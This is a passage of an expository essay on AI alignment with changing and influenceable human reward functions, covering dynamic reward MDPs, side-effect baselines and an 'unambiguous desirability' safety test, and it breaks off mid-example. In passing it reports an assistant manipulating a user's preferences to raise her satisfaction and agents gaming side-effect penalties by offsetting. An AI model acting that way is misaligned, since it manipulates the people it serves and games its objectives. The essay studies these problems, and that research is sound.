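# Choosing safe policies when human reward functions are uncertain or change

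## Reward functions that change, and a model of them

Most methods for making an AI system serve a person rely on a reward function, a rule that scores each possible outcome, with higher scores for outcomes the person prefers. Developers estimate this function from the person's ratings, choices or behaviour, then train the system to collect as much reward as it can. These methods assume that the person has one reward function and that it stays the same. But people change their minds, and a system that talks with someone every day may contribute to the change. The person may then judge the system by one reward function before it acts and by another afterwards, and developers have to decide how it should behave without knowing which is right.

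*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the case of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order her a burger. The assistant must either override her current request or break its promise to her earlier self. The problem is worse if the assistant helped cause the change. Suppose its developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and in training it did better by soothing her worries than by nagging her about her diet. It then soothes her until she stops worrying and is content with her meals and with the assistant, though the Alice who first asked for help might be appalled.

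Such an effect can be unintended. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) mentions a recommender system that optimises for immediate enjoyment and so drifts towards short, fast, highly stimulating content, which can alter what its users are inclined to want. There is also some experimental evidence, though only on whether people prefer to share emotional experiences with a human or an AI. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people which they would prefer, then randomly assigned them to one or the other for five minutes of text chat. Those who talked to the AI became more willing to choose it again, whether or not they had originally wanted it. In a separate study with OpenAI, the same researchers followed 981 people through 28 days of short daily conversations with an AI. Preferences shifted from humans towards AI, but only when the conversations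 turned personal. Some of this may be learning, as when a person who expected a chatbot to be useless finds that it isn't. Learning of this kind still changes how the person rates the assistant's actions, so a model of the problem has to account for it.

### The ordinary model

The standard model of step-by-step decisions is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has four parts, $\langle S, A, T, R \rangle$. $S$ is the set of states the world can be in, and $A$ is the set of actions the agent can take. The transition function $T(s' \mid s, a)$ gives the probability that the next state is $s'$ when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. "Markov" means that this probability doesn't depend on anything that happened before $s$. The reward function $R(s, a, s')$ gives the score for that step. For an assistant that orders food, the state might be the contents of the kitchen and the time of day,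 and an action might be an order from a particular shop.

A policy, written $\pi$, is a rule that says which action the agent takes in each situation, possibly at random. The horizon $H$ is the number of steps over which the rewards count. The agent's task is to find a policy with the highest expected total,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\right].$$

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) explains that a reward function and a discount factor (a number that makes later rewards count for less) together rank whole courses of events by their total reward. The sum above has no discount, but it also produces such a ranking. With a single $R$ there is only one ranking, so nobody has to choose whose ranking to use. In a finite problem, at least one policy ranks highest.

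### Letting the reward function move

Carroll and colleagues extend this to a dynamic reward MDP, or DR-MDP, which is a tuple $\langle S, \Theta, A, T, R_\theta \rangle$. The new part is $\Theta$, a set of cognitive states. A cognitive state $\theta$ is whatever in the person fixes how they evaluate the agent's actions at a given time. The transition function now covers the world and the person together:

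$$T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t).$$

One action can change both the environment and the person's reward function. If the assistant orders a burger and adds a reassuring remark about cholesterol, it changes the kitchen and perhaps Alice too. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) uses the term "endogenous non-stationarity" for problems in which deploying a policy shifts the dynamics or the reward function. A DR-MDP accounts for changes in the person by including their reactions to the agent in $T$, which itself stays fixed.

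The model replaces the single reward function with a family of them, one $R_\theta$ for each cognitive state $\theta$. $R_\theta$ gives the scores that a person in state $\theta$ assigns to any step, including steps taken when they are in a different state. For example, while Alice is worried about her health, she has an opinion about the burgers she might eat next month when she is carefree. An ordinary reward function cannot represent that opinion once she stops worrying.

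The contents of $\theta$ are not clear-cut. Carroll and colleagues informally define a person's reward function as the output of the best available reward-learning technique applied to the person in a given state. Present techniques cannot separate preferences from beliefs, moods or hunger, so $\theta$ includes all of these. Carroll and colleagues would rather not say that a person's reward function has changed because she doesn't want breakfast right after eating breakfast, and a modeller who can separate these factors from preferences may put them in $s$ instead. That choice also requires judgement, since a modeller who puts beliefs in the state, for instance, would want to make sure that the agent cannot raise its score by deceiving her.

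To compare policies one also needs a total for each reward function. The expected utility under $\theta$ is

$$EU_\theta(\pi) = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\big].$$

Each expectation is over the trajectories that $\pi$ produces as the person's cognitive state changes according to $T$, but the reward function used to score them stays fixed. The policy may respond to these changes, and in general the best action can depend on $s$, the current $\theta$ and the step $t$.

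Maximising $EU_\theta$ for one chosen $\theta$ is an ordinary MDP problem. The difficulty arises when different $\theta$ have different optimal policies. Carroll and colleagues call a DR-MDP normatively ambiguous if no policy is optimal under all reachable reward functions. A reward function is reachable if at least one policy gives its cognitive state a probability above zero at some step.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

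Their smallest example has a man called Bob and a system that can, at each step, either do nothing or expose him to conspiracy theories. There is only one state of the world, so everything of interest happens in Bob. If the system influences him, he is a conspiracy theorist at the next step. If it does nothing, he goes back to his natural state, which is also where he starts. The rewards per step are these:

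| | Do nothing | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| $R_{\text{natural}}$ | 10 | −100 |
| $R_{\text{influenced}}$ | −100 | 100 |

Natural Bob wants the system never to show him this material, and Influenced Bob wants the system always to show it. Each preference applies whether or not Bob believes the material at the time.

It takes two lines to show that no policy is optimal for both. The rewards depend only on the action, so all that matters about a policy is $n$, the expected number of steps out of $H$ on which it influences Bob. Then

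$$EU_{\text{natural}} = 10(H-n) - 100n = 10H - 110n,$$
$$EU_{\text{influenced}} = -100(H-n) + 100n = 200n - 100H.$$

As $n$ grows, the total under the natural reward function falls and the total under the influenced one rises, so only $n = 0$ maximises the first and only $n = H$ maximises the second. Over ten steps, never influencing Bob scores 100 under the natural reward function and −1,000 under the influenced one, while always influencing him scores −1,000 and 1,000. Tossing a fair coin at each step to decide whether to influence him scores −450 and 0 on average, which maximises neither total.

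One possible way out is for the system to observe Bob and give him whatever he wants at the moment. Since he starts out natural, this policy does nothing and he stays natural. He never becomes the conspiracy theorist who would have complained, so it may seem unclear why the conspiracy theorist's scores should count. Carroll and colleagues count every cognitive state that some policy could have brought about. One reason to do so is that the same policy would have fed Bob conspiracy theories forever if he had been a conspiracy theorist on the first day, so the outcome depends on the state he happened to be in when the system started.

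Any four scores that rank doing nothing first in the top row and second in the bottom row produce the ambiguity, whatever their size. One can doubt whether natural Bob would give −100 to conspiracy material at a time when he already believes it. Carroll and colleagues suspect that a man with a low opinion of conspiracy theorists might object to that case most of all. They chose the values as plausible answers from a person asked to score each possible step during reward learning, not as measurements of real people.

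### What more data can settle

Bob's case differs from the problem researchers have studied for years, in which an agent does not know a person's reward function. This difference determines what kind of solution can work.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a human and a robot who both receive the human's reward. A random draw at the start sets the reward parameter, again written $\theta$, which then stays constant. Only the human sees its value. The robot starts with probabilities over the possible values of $\theta$ and revises them as it watches the human act. The paper proves that some optimal pair of policies depends only on those probabilities and the current state, so the robot doesn't need to store anything else about the past.

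In one of their examples, the human first makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple $1 - \theta$, for some $\theta$ between 0 and 1. Making 90 paperclips is better than making the mixed batch if the robot's average estimate of $\theta$ is above 5/9. Suppose that all values of $\theta$ are equally likely beforehand and that the human makes the two items she values most. If she makes two paperclips, the robot can infer that $\theta$ is above one half. Its average estimate rises to 3/4, so it makes 90 paperclips. If $\theta$ is actually 0.52, this is a mistake, because the paperclips are worth 46.8 and the mixed batch would have been worth 50. Better information could have prevented the mistake, because $\theta$ has a true value that the robot could learn more about.

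The number of possible reward functions has little to do with whether a person's reward function changes. Bob has two reward functions, while *AssistanceZero* (2025) has roughly $10^{400}$ possible reward parameters but uses only one throughout each game.

The additional data must be of the right kind. Many reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal (one that scores everything at zero makes all behaviour optimal), and *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) restates the known result that inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from behaviour, cannot recover the exact function. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes that this problem persists while the observer sees only one task, and proposes using several. According to *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (2021), a learner can also solve it by probing the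 other agent's responses, if the learner has enough power over what happens next. Evidence can therefore reduce uncertainty about one fixed reward function, and under good conditions remove it.

Even if the system has the table above and knows exactly what each action does to Bob, the two rows still conflict, and more observation can't resolve this. Carroll and colleagues assume this knowledge throughout (learning the functions from data brings its own problems) and conclude that the difficulty lies in preference change itself. Predicting what Bob's reward function will be next month doesn't help either, because that depends on the policy the developers are trying to choose.

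*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) considers an intermediate case, in which the human's preferences may differ from round to round but the whole sequence is fixed before the first round begins. The assistant has to keep up with these changes, and one could still argue over which of the person's successive preferences deserve weight. But because the sequence is fixed in advance, the assistant cannot gain by making the person easier to please.

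Carroll and colleagues use a second example to show the limits of data more plainly. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone. An AI personal trainer can leave her alone or nudge her to exercise, which leaves her energised. Tired Diana assigns a reward of 10 to being left alone and −100 to a nudge. Energised Diana assigns −100 to being left alone and 100 to a nudge, even for times when she is tired. The states, actions, transitions and rewards all match Bob's. Yet many people who side with natural Bob will be tempted to side with energised Diana, and no rule based only on the mathematical structure can favour both. Carroll and colleagues grant that this relies on an incomplete description, because a richer model would include what makes exercise different from conspiracy theories. They doubt that anyone could elicit all such facts in practice. That seems right for an assistant that has to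 deal with hobbies, politics and diet in the same afternoon, though some further fact might still decide each case.

### Putting θ into the state

A reader who knows MDPs may think all this is unnecessary, because Bob's cognitive state is a fact about the world and could be included in the state, as $\dot{s} = (s, \theta)$, with a single reward function $R(\dot{s}, a, \dot{s}')$.

Adding the cognitive state to the state works perfectly well for the dynamics, but it leaves the rewards ambiguous. On the first step where the system influences Bob, he starts out natural and ends up a conspiracy theorist, and the single reward function needs one number for that step. The number is −100 according to his cognitive state at the beginning and 100 according to his cognitive state at the end, and a compromise might be 0. The augmented state contains all the relevant information, but it gives no reason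 to choose one of these numbers over the others.

Most people would probably score each step with $R_{\theta_t}$, the reward function the person has at the beginning of that step. Carroll and colleagues stress that this is one objective among several and that there are arguments against it, so adopting it by habit is still a choice. It also discards information. On the second day of the influence, Bob is a conspiracy theorist and the step scores 100, but natural Bob's −100 for the same step no longer appears anywhere. The DR-MDP instead leaves the single reward function unspecified until someone has argued for a particular one. It keeps the scores that each version of the person gives to every step, so one can see what a given choice leaves out.

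### Choosing a utility for whole trajectories

The objection is partly right, because an ordinary MDP is enough once somebody has made the choice. A trajectory $\xi$ is the full record of states, cognitive states and actions over the $H$ steps, and a utility function $U(\xi)$ gives each trajectory one number. Carroll and colleagues prove that for any such $U$ there is an MDP with the same optimal policies.

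The construction replaces the current state with the entire history so far, $\dot{s}_t = (s_0, \theta_0, a_0, \dots, s_t, \theta_t)$. Each transition appends the latest action and its results to the history. The reward is zero at every step except the last, where it is $U(\xi)$, which can be computed from the full history. The total reward along any trajectory is then exactly $U(\xi)$, so a policy maximises expected reward in the new model if and only if it maximises expected utility in the old one. The drawback is the new model's size. In Bob's case the actions determine everything else, and ten steps already produce 1,024 complete histories. Some choices of $U$ allow a smaller state. If $U$ scores each step with the current reward function, the pair $(s_t, \theta_t)$ can replace the history.

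The theorem holds for every $U$, so it doesn't help anyone choose one. The obvious candidate for Bob is the average of his two reward functions. Under this average, doing nothing scores −45 per step and influencing him scores 0, so the system should make him a conspiracy theorist. But if influenced Bob had reported the same likes and dislikes on a scale half as large, with rewards of −50 and 50, doing nothing would score −20 and influencing him −25, so the system should do nothing. Averaging assumes that a point of reward means the same to both Bobs, and Carroll and colleagues note that philosophers and economists dispute comparisons of this kind. Comparing policies under $R_{\text{natural}}$ alone, or under $R_{\text{influenced}}$ alone, doesn't require that assumption.

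## Doing nothing as the standard of comparison

A developer who compares policies within one reward function doesn't need to know whether a point means the same to both Bobs, but still has to decide which policy to compare a proposal with. A policy's total can't be judged on its own because the zero point is arbitrary. Suppose influenced Bob had made every score 100 points higher. Over ten steps, each policy's total under $R_{\text{influenced}}$ would rise by 1,000, so doing nothing would score 0 instead of −1,000, although his ranking of policies would be the same. A rule such as "no reward function may give a negative total" would therefore depend on the choice of zero. The difference between two policies' totals doesn't depend on it, because the added constant cancels. Multiplying all the scores by a positive number changes the size of the difference but not its sign.

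A safety criterion needs a standard that at least one policy can meet under every reward function. A single reference policy provides such a standard, since the reference policy itself always meets it. Comparing a proposal with the best policy for each reward function would not work in a normatively ambiguous problem, because every policy falls short of the best under at least one reward function.

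### Inaction, natural change and influence

Carroll and colleagues choose doing nothing as the reference. They assume that the set of actions includes a "do nothing" action, $a_{\text{noop}}$, and define the inaction policy $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ as the policy that always takes it. The gain of a policy under $\theta$ is then

$$EU_\theta(\pi) - EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}),$$

and their safety test requires this to be zero or more for every $\theta$. The coin-tossing policy in Bob's case has a gain of −550 under his natural reward function and 1,000 under his influenced one, so it fails.

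The inaction policy also gives them a definition of influence. People change without any help from an AI system, so the mere fact that someone's reward function has changed doesn't show that the system influenced them. Let $\xi^\theta = (\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1})$ be the sequence of cognitive states a person passes through. The natural reward evolution is the probability distribution over these sequences when the system does nothing, $\mathbb{P}(\xi^\theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})$. A policy $\pi$ influences the person's reward function if

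$$\mathbb{P}(\xi^\theta \mid \pi) \neq \mathbb{P}(\xi^\theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}}).$$

If Alice would have stopped worrying about her health by spring anyway, an assistant influences her by keeping her worried, but not by letting the worry fade by then. The definition compares distributions because more than one course of events might have followed if the assistant had done nothing. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which presents a simulated environment for testing side effects, handles randomness similarly, by sampling many outcomes in which the agent takes no actions and using their whole distribution as the baseline.

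Carroll and colleagues say that an objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that is optimal for it influences the person, even by accident. For example, an agent rewarded only for behaving as randomly as possible gains nothing from changing anybody's mind, but if random behaviour does change minds, they still count this as an incentive for influence. Some earlier definitions would call it a side effect.

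Influence and gain measure different things. A therapy chatbot has to influence people to be useful. Conversely, a system could leave Bob alone for nine steps and show him conspiracy theories on the tenth. That would change his cognitive state only after the last state in the sequence, so it wouldn't count as influence under the definition, but it would cut his natural total from 100 to −10.

### Three baselines from research on side effects

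Researchers who study side effects, such as an agent breaking a vase because its reward function didn't mention vases, had to make the same choice earlier. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the agent's reward at each step:

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \cdot d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1}).$$

Here $s'$ is a baseline state, $d$ measures how far the actual state deviates from it, and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. They consider three baselines. The starting state is the world as it was when the agent began. The inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had never acted. The stepwise inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had acted as it did until the previous step and then done nothing.

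A made-up medical case shows how much judgments of gain can differ between these standards of comparison. A patient has a disease that slowly gets worse. An agent decides whether to start a course of treatment and, halfway through, whether to finish it, switch to a weaker drug or stop. Stopping halfway causes a relapse that leaves the patient worse off than no treatment would have. If the patient stayed as well as on the first day, the total reward would be 80. The last column shows the comparison made halfway through treatment.

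| Course of events | Total | Against the starting state (80) | Against inaction from the start (50) | Against inaction from halfway (20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never treat | 50 | −30 | 0 | n/a |
| Start and finish | 70 | −10 | +20 | +50 |
| Start, then switch | 35 | −45 | −15 | +15 |
| Start, then stop | 20 | −60 | −30 | 0 |

If outcomes are compared with the starting state, every option fails, including leaving the patient alone, because changes caused by the disease count against the agent. In one experiment by Krakovna and colleagues, set in a small grid world, a dish of sushi moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer. The agent can reach its goal just as quickly whether or not it touches the dish. With the starting state as the baseline, two of the three kinds of penalty they tested led the agent to take the sushi off the belt, so that the customer couldn't eat it. The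 same baseline would give an agent a reason to stop people from changing their minds on their own.

Comparing with inaction from the current step has a different fault. Halfway through treatment, switching to the weaker drug looks like an improvement because doing nothing from then on would lead to a relapse that the agent itself made possible. *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020) gives a household example. An agent opens the front door to go to the shop. The door will now stay open if the agent does nothing, so the agent has no reason to close it.

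At the first decision, the stepwise comparison is too strict. To catch delayed effects, Krakovna and colleagues add inaction rollouts, which predict what follows if the agent does nothing after the current step. Starting treatment and then doing nothing gives 20, while never starting gives 50, so the first dose counts as a loss of 30. An agent bound by this comparison would refuse to start a course worth 70. If someone else had started it, the agent would accept a switch that leaves the patient worse off than no treatment. Stuart Armstrong argues in the comments on Vika's post that the stepwise penalty is inconsistent over time, and the medical case supports his argument.

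When policies are compared with inaction from the start, the full course passes and the other two treatments fail. Carroll and colleagues make this kind of comparison, over the whole horizon. The same baseline caused a problem in another of Krakovna and colleagues' experiments, in which the agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. The vase would have broken without the agent, so the intact vase counted as a deviation from the baseline. With several of the penalties, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break. This behaviour, known as offsetting, arises because the penalties apply to differences from the baseline even when they are improvements. A test based on expected utility removes this incentive, since anyone who values the vase counts the rescue as a gain and the breakage as a loss.

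Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, describe a penalty that comes closer to Carroll and colleagues' criterion because it also uses many reward functions. The method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent the reward

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R_{\text{env}}(s,a) - \frac{\lambda}{|\mathcal{R}|}\sum_{R_i \in \mathcal{R}} \big|Q^*_{R_i}(s,a) - Q^*_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)\big|.$$

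$R_{\text{env}}$ is the reward for the task, $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty, $\mathcal{R}$ is a set of auxiliary reward functions $R_i$, and $\varnothing$ is the "do nothing" action. $Q^*_{R_i}(s,a)$ is the highest total reward the agent could still achieve under $R_i$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The penalty measures how much an action changes what the agent could achieve, compared with doing nothing at that step.

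The absolute value penalizes an increase as much as a decrease. If the patient's reward function is in $\mathcal{R}$ and the chance to treat won't come again, starting treatment raises the best achievable total from 50 to 70, and the agent receives a penalty for a change of 20. Averaging can also hide one large change among many small ones. These features make more sense for the problem Turner and colleagues address, where there is one true reward function and the designer will reveal it later. They prove that the best policy in the meantime balances average reward against the ability to serve whichever function turns out to be true. Bob has no such function to reveal, so keeping options open doesn't determine which Bob the system should serve.

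### When doing nothing is dangerous, or impossible

Doing nothing is usually safe for a cleaning robot, but Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, point out that it would probably cause a crash if the agent were driving on a motorway. Returning to the starting state doesn't necessarily help, because the agent may have taken over from a human when the car was already moving. Krakovna and colleagues describe a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. A stepwise penalty, which compares each action with doing nothing at that step, then gives the agent no reason to avoid spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilled it anyway.

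The gain test has the same weakness on a larger scale, because almost any policy passes when doing nothing would be disastrous. Passengers in almost any cognitive state prefer a frightening ride to a crash, so a reckless driver who reaches the destination passes easily. Krakovna and colleagues suggest "following the road" as a better form of inaction for the car, but they note that such a baseline is hard to define without referring to the specific task.

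A recommender system cannot do nothing, because it has to show users something. Carroll and colleagues describe a site that can show either ordinary news or clickbait, which users enjoy at first but which later makes them lose trust in the recommendations. They treat showing the news as the "do nothing" action because a site that ranks items by upvotes would show it by default, though they admit that this is somewhat arbitrary. They also list baselines used in research on algorithmic amplification, which studies how far platforms' algorithms promote some content over others. The most common is perhaps a feed in reverse chronological order, and others are a different recommender, random recommendations and no platform at all.

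The choice of baseline can determine whether a recommender appears to help or harm a person. If the accounts she follows mostly post arguments, a recommender that shows her slightly fewer of them may be better for her than the chronological feed but worse than having no account. Developers have an interest in a baseline that is easy to beat, so it would be wise to choose it before anyone sees the results.

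Some people get worse without help, such as a man with depression who will withdraw from his friends if nobody intervenes. Under a reward function in which recovery is rewarded, doing nothing is a low standard that a chatbot can meet by barely slowing his decline. But in his worst state he may want everyone to leave him alone. Doing nothing leads to that state, so it is reachable and the test has to include its reward function. If help has a negative gain under that function, as it may, the test rules out helping him because of the wishes he would have if the system didn't help.

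### An existing system as the baseline

In the formula for gain, developers can replace the inaction policy $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ with any policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ whose results they can predict, such as a simple rule that experts trust or the system already in use. Lindner and colleagues consider a safe policy designed by experts, though they warn that designing one takes time and isn't always feasible. In a comment on Vika's post, TurnTrout suggests training a "dumber" policy to represent what should normally happen. An advantage of using an existing system is that developers can estimate how well it does from its records.

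The disadvantage is that the reference policy's faults become part of the standard. Suppose Bob's current system is the coin-tossing one, which totals −450 (natural) and 0 (influenced). A replacement must do at least as well on both totals. The first condition requires $100 - 110n \geq -450$, where $n$ is again the expected number of steps on which the replacement influences Bob, so $n$ can be at most 5. The second requires $200n - 1{,}000 \geq 0$, so $n$ must be at least 5. Every acceptable replacement therefore shows Bob conspiracy theories on an average of five steps out of ten. Switching the system off fails the test because influenced Bob would lose 1,000 points.

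This can't happen if the old system passes the test against inaction. Its total is then at least as high as inaction's under every reward function, so any replacement that matches or beats it also passes against inaction. Developers who want to use an existing system as the baseline should first check that it passes this test.

The baseline determines what a developer can claim for a policy that passes:

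| Baseline | What passing means under every reward function considered | What it can still allow |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Things go at least as well, on average, as if the first day's conditions had lasted | Blocking changes that would have happened anyway |
| Inaction from the start | The policy does at least as well, on average, as an idle system | Serious neglect, if an idle system would be disastrous |
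| Inaction from the current step | Carrying on is at least as good as stopping now | Harm already done, and dependence the system has created |
| Existing system | Nobody loses, on average, by the replacement | Whatever harm the old system was doing |
| Trusted simple policy | The policy does at least as well, on average, as the simple rule | The simple rule's mistakes |
| System never deployed | The system's introduction costs nothing, on average | Giving much less help than it could |

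### Does inaction deserve the privilege?

It may seem wrong to give doing nothing a special status. A doctor who watches a patient decline without prescribing anything hasn't behaved well just because she did nothing. Philosophers who think that doing harm is worse than allowing it face a related difficulty, the paralysis argument of William MacAskill and Andreas Mogensen. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* explains that everyday actions have indirect effects far into the future. Nobody can foresee most of these effects, and there is no reason to think they include more benefit than harm. If harms we cause count for more than equal benefits, we seem obliged to do as little as possible, since we would then only be allowing whatever happens.

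Carroll and colleagues' test doesn't lead to paralysis by this route. Expected utility under a single $\theta$ gives harms and benefits equal weight, so unforeseeable effects that balance on average don't count against acting. The test favors inaction because of how it combines the reward functions. A policy fails if it does worse than inaction under any one of them, however much it gains under the others, while inaction passes even if every other policy would be far better under most of them. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this risk of favoring inaction.

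The baseline is best understood as the world without the system, not as a claim about how anyone should behave. Carroll and colleagues describe their aim as outcomes that are unambiguously better than they would be without the system. Vika similarly defends the baseline in impact measures as a description of what happens by default. If developers never deploy an agent and someone dies, the death isn't part of the agent's impact. This seems like the right way to decide which outcomes to attribute to a system. But it doesn't excuse developers who could easily have built something more helpful, and a system that passes this comparison meets only a minimum standard.

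The reply also depends on an idle system being equivalent to no system, and often it isn't. Lindner and colleagues note that an agent's mere presence can affect its environment. A crisis chatbot that never answers may be worse than no chatbot, because the person writing to it might otherwise have rung a friend. A hospital that has dismissed its night nurses because it has a monitoring system can't restore the earlier situation by switching the system off. In such cases the "do nothing" action in the model has to represent what people would do if the system had never been there, including whatever they would use instead. To estimate this baseline in a trial, the developers would have to withhold the app from half the participants, rather than give it to everyone and silence it for half.

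## No reward function left worse off than under inaction

Carroll and colleagues call their safety test unambiguous desirability, or UD. A policy $\pi$ passes if none of its gains is negative, that is, if

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \geq EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for all } \theta \in \Theta.$$

A policy passes if it does at least as well on average as an idle system when scored by the person's reward function in every reachable cognitive state. The likelihood of a state doesn't matter, so one that would arise once in a million runs can make a policy fail just as the person's present state can. Showing that a policy passes therefore requires checking every reward function, since it fails if it does worse than an idle system under any of them.

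### Bob, and a choice of career

If the system influences Bob on $n$ steps on average, its gains are $-110n$ under his natural reward function and $200n$ under his influenced one. The first gain is negative unless $n = 0$, so even a system that shows Bob one conspiracy video with a probability of 1% fails, with a gain of −1.1 under his natural reward function.

Some policies other than inaction also have $n = 0$. One is the policy that gives Bob whatever he wants at the moment, which passes because he starts out natural. The test evaluates a policy from the model's starting point, so developers who are unsure of that point should include their uncertainty in the model. This policy would influence Bob on all ten steps if he started out as a conspiracy theorist. If the chance of that is 1%, the policy influences him on 0.1 steps on average, so its gain under the natural reward function is −11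 and it fails.

Carroll and colleagues also give a case in which the test leaves room for action. Taylor can't decide between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. An AI system can encourage either career or leave Taylor stuck, and it makes only one decision. Taylor the cook would rather have become a cook, Taylor the teacher would rather have become a teacher, and Taylor in the present undecided state likes both equally. All three agree that staying stuck is worst. The argument needs only these rankings, but some made-up numbers that fit them will be useful later:

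| | Leave Taylor stuck | Encourage cooking | Encourage teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| $R_{\text{stuck}}$ | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| $R_{\text{cook}}$ | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| $R_{\text{teacher}}$ | 0 | 1 | 3 |

Both kinds of encouragement have a positive gain in every row, so both pass. The case is still normatively ambiguous, because no policy is best for both the cook and the teacher. A policy can pass the test even when different policies are best under different reward functions, as long as it is no worse than doing nothing under each of them. That condition is an assumption of the example, since a cook might be so devoted to cooking that she would rather have stayed undecided than taught. If Taylor the teacher scored cooking at −1 instead of 1, encouraging cooking would fail.

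### What follows from the definition

Inaction always passes this test because its gain is zero under every reward function. So there is always at least one policy that passes, but passing is not evidence that a system helps anyone.

Rescaling a reward function doesn't change which policies pass, because neither shifting its zero point nor multiplying it by a positive number changes the sign of a gain. Each reward function can have its own scale, so multiplying only the teacher's row in Taylor's table by a thousand would leave the same policies passing. But the rescaling has to apply to the whole row. An error in one score relative to the others in its row can change whether a policy passes, as the change from 1 to −1 did.

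Adding reward functions can shrink the set of policies that satisfy the inequality but can't enlarge it, because any policy that satisfies the inequality for all the reward functions also satisfies it for the original ones. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same happens if developers include cognitive states that nobody can reach, such as that of an ideally informed version of the person.

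Some additions change nothing, however. Suppose a new reward function is a weighted sum of the existing ones, $R_{\text{new}} = \sum_\theta w_\theta R_\theta$, with no negative weights. Its gain is the same weighted sum of the existing gains:

$$EU_{\text{new}}(\pi) - EU_{\text{new}}(\pi_{\text{noop}}) = \sum_\theta w_\theta \big[EU_\theta(\pi) - EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}})\big].$$

If none of the gains on the right is negative, the sum isn't negative either, so a version of Taylor whose scores lie halfway between the cook's and the teacher's needs no separate check.

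The same equation is useful to people who disagree about how much each version of a person should count. Carroll and colleagues report that the philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes that people facing such decisions take a weighted average of their different selves' utilities, and that it remains unclear how to choose the weights. A UD policy does at least as well as inaction for any weights, as long as the same weights apply to both policies. If a policy has a negative gain under some $\theta$, a person who gives all the weight to that $\theta$ will prefer inaction. So the UD policies are exactly those that everyone can accept over inaction, whatever weights they favour.

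Finally, a mixture of two UD policies is also UD. Suppose the system follows $\pi_1$ with probability $p$ and $\pi_2$ otherwise, choosing once at the start. Its expected utility under each $\theta$ is

$$p\,EU_\theta(\pi_1) + (1-p)\,EU_\theta(\pi_2),$$

so its gain is an average of two numbers that are zero or more. The system could toss a coin between Taylor's two careers, or run a passing policy for a tenth of its users and leave the others alone.

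To get the benefit of a mixture of policies, the system has to pick one at random at the start and follow it throughout. Suppose a patient gains 10 points from taking either of two drugs for two days but loses 50 if she takes one of each. Giving her the same drug on both days leaves her better off than inaction, whichever drug it is. If the system tosses a new coin each day to choose the drug, she gets one of each half the time and loses 20 points on average.

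A policy that fails this test still fails when mixed with inaction, because its negative gain shrinks but stays negative. Mixing it with a better policy can produce one that passes. For example, encouraging cooking fails if Taylor the teacher scores cooking at −1, but the coin toss between the two careers passes, with gains of 10, 7 and 1 under the three reward functions.

### Influence, consent and efficiency

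A UD policy can change people's reward functions, even though the aim is to avoid manipulating them. For example, a policy of encouraging Taylor to cook is UD, although it gives Taylor a cook's preferences. (This change would count as influence under the formal definition only if the system had a second decision to make.) Conversely, an assistant that books Taylor a needlessly expensive train every week may not affect Taylor's reward function, but it fails the UD test under any reward function that penalizes wasting money.

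A policy can also pass without the person's consent. Suppose Taylor has told the assistant to stay out of the decision, and it argues for cooking school anyway. If the scores in the table still hold, this policy is UD, because the test only compares scores. Developers could try to account for the objection by lowering the score of actions that go against an instruction. But if the penalty were 3 points, the undecided Taylor's gain from cooking would fall from 10 to 7, and the policy would still pass. People usually treat a refusal of consent as a veto, but here a large enough benefit can outweigh it. Consent doesn't guarantee a pass either, since influenced Bob gladly agrees to every conspiracy video and the policy of showing them still fails.

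Carroll and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in the model, which is that a reward function can represent a view about influence only indirectly, through the scores it gives to states and actions. They suggest letting reward functions also score the change from one reward function to another. This would capture more of what people mean by autonomy, but an objection to being changed would still be one score among others, which could outweigh it.

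A UD policy can also be Pareto inefficient. A policy is Pareto efficient if no other policy is at least as good under every reward function and better under at least one. Leaving Taylor stuck is UD but inefficient, because encouraging either career is better under all three reward functions. In Bob's case, every extra step of influence lowers the total reward under one reward function and raises it under the other, so every policy is efficient, including the one that always influences him, which is not UD.

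### Losses that an average can hide

Expected utility is an average over everything that might happen, and a policy can have a good average while often turning out badly. Suppose the assistant could persuade Taylor to put some savings into a restaurant. Half the time the result is 30 points better than staying stuck, and half the time it is 10 points worse. To keep things simple, let all three reward functions agree on these numbers. The gain is then

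$$\tfrac{1}{2}(30) + \tfrac{1}{2}(-10) = 10$$

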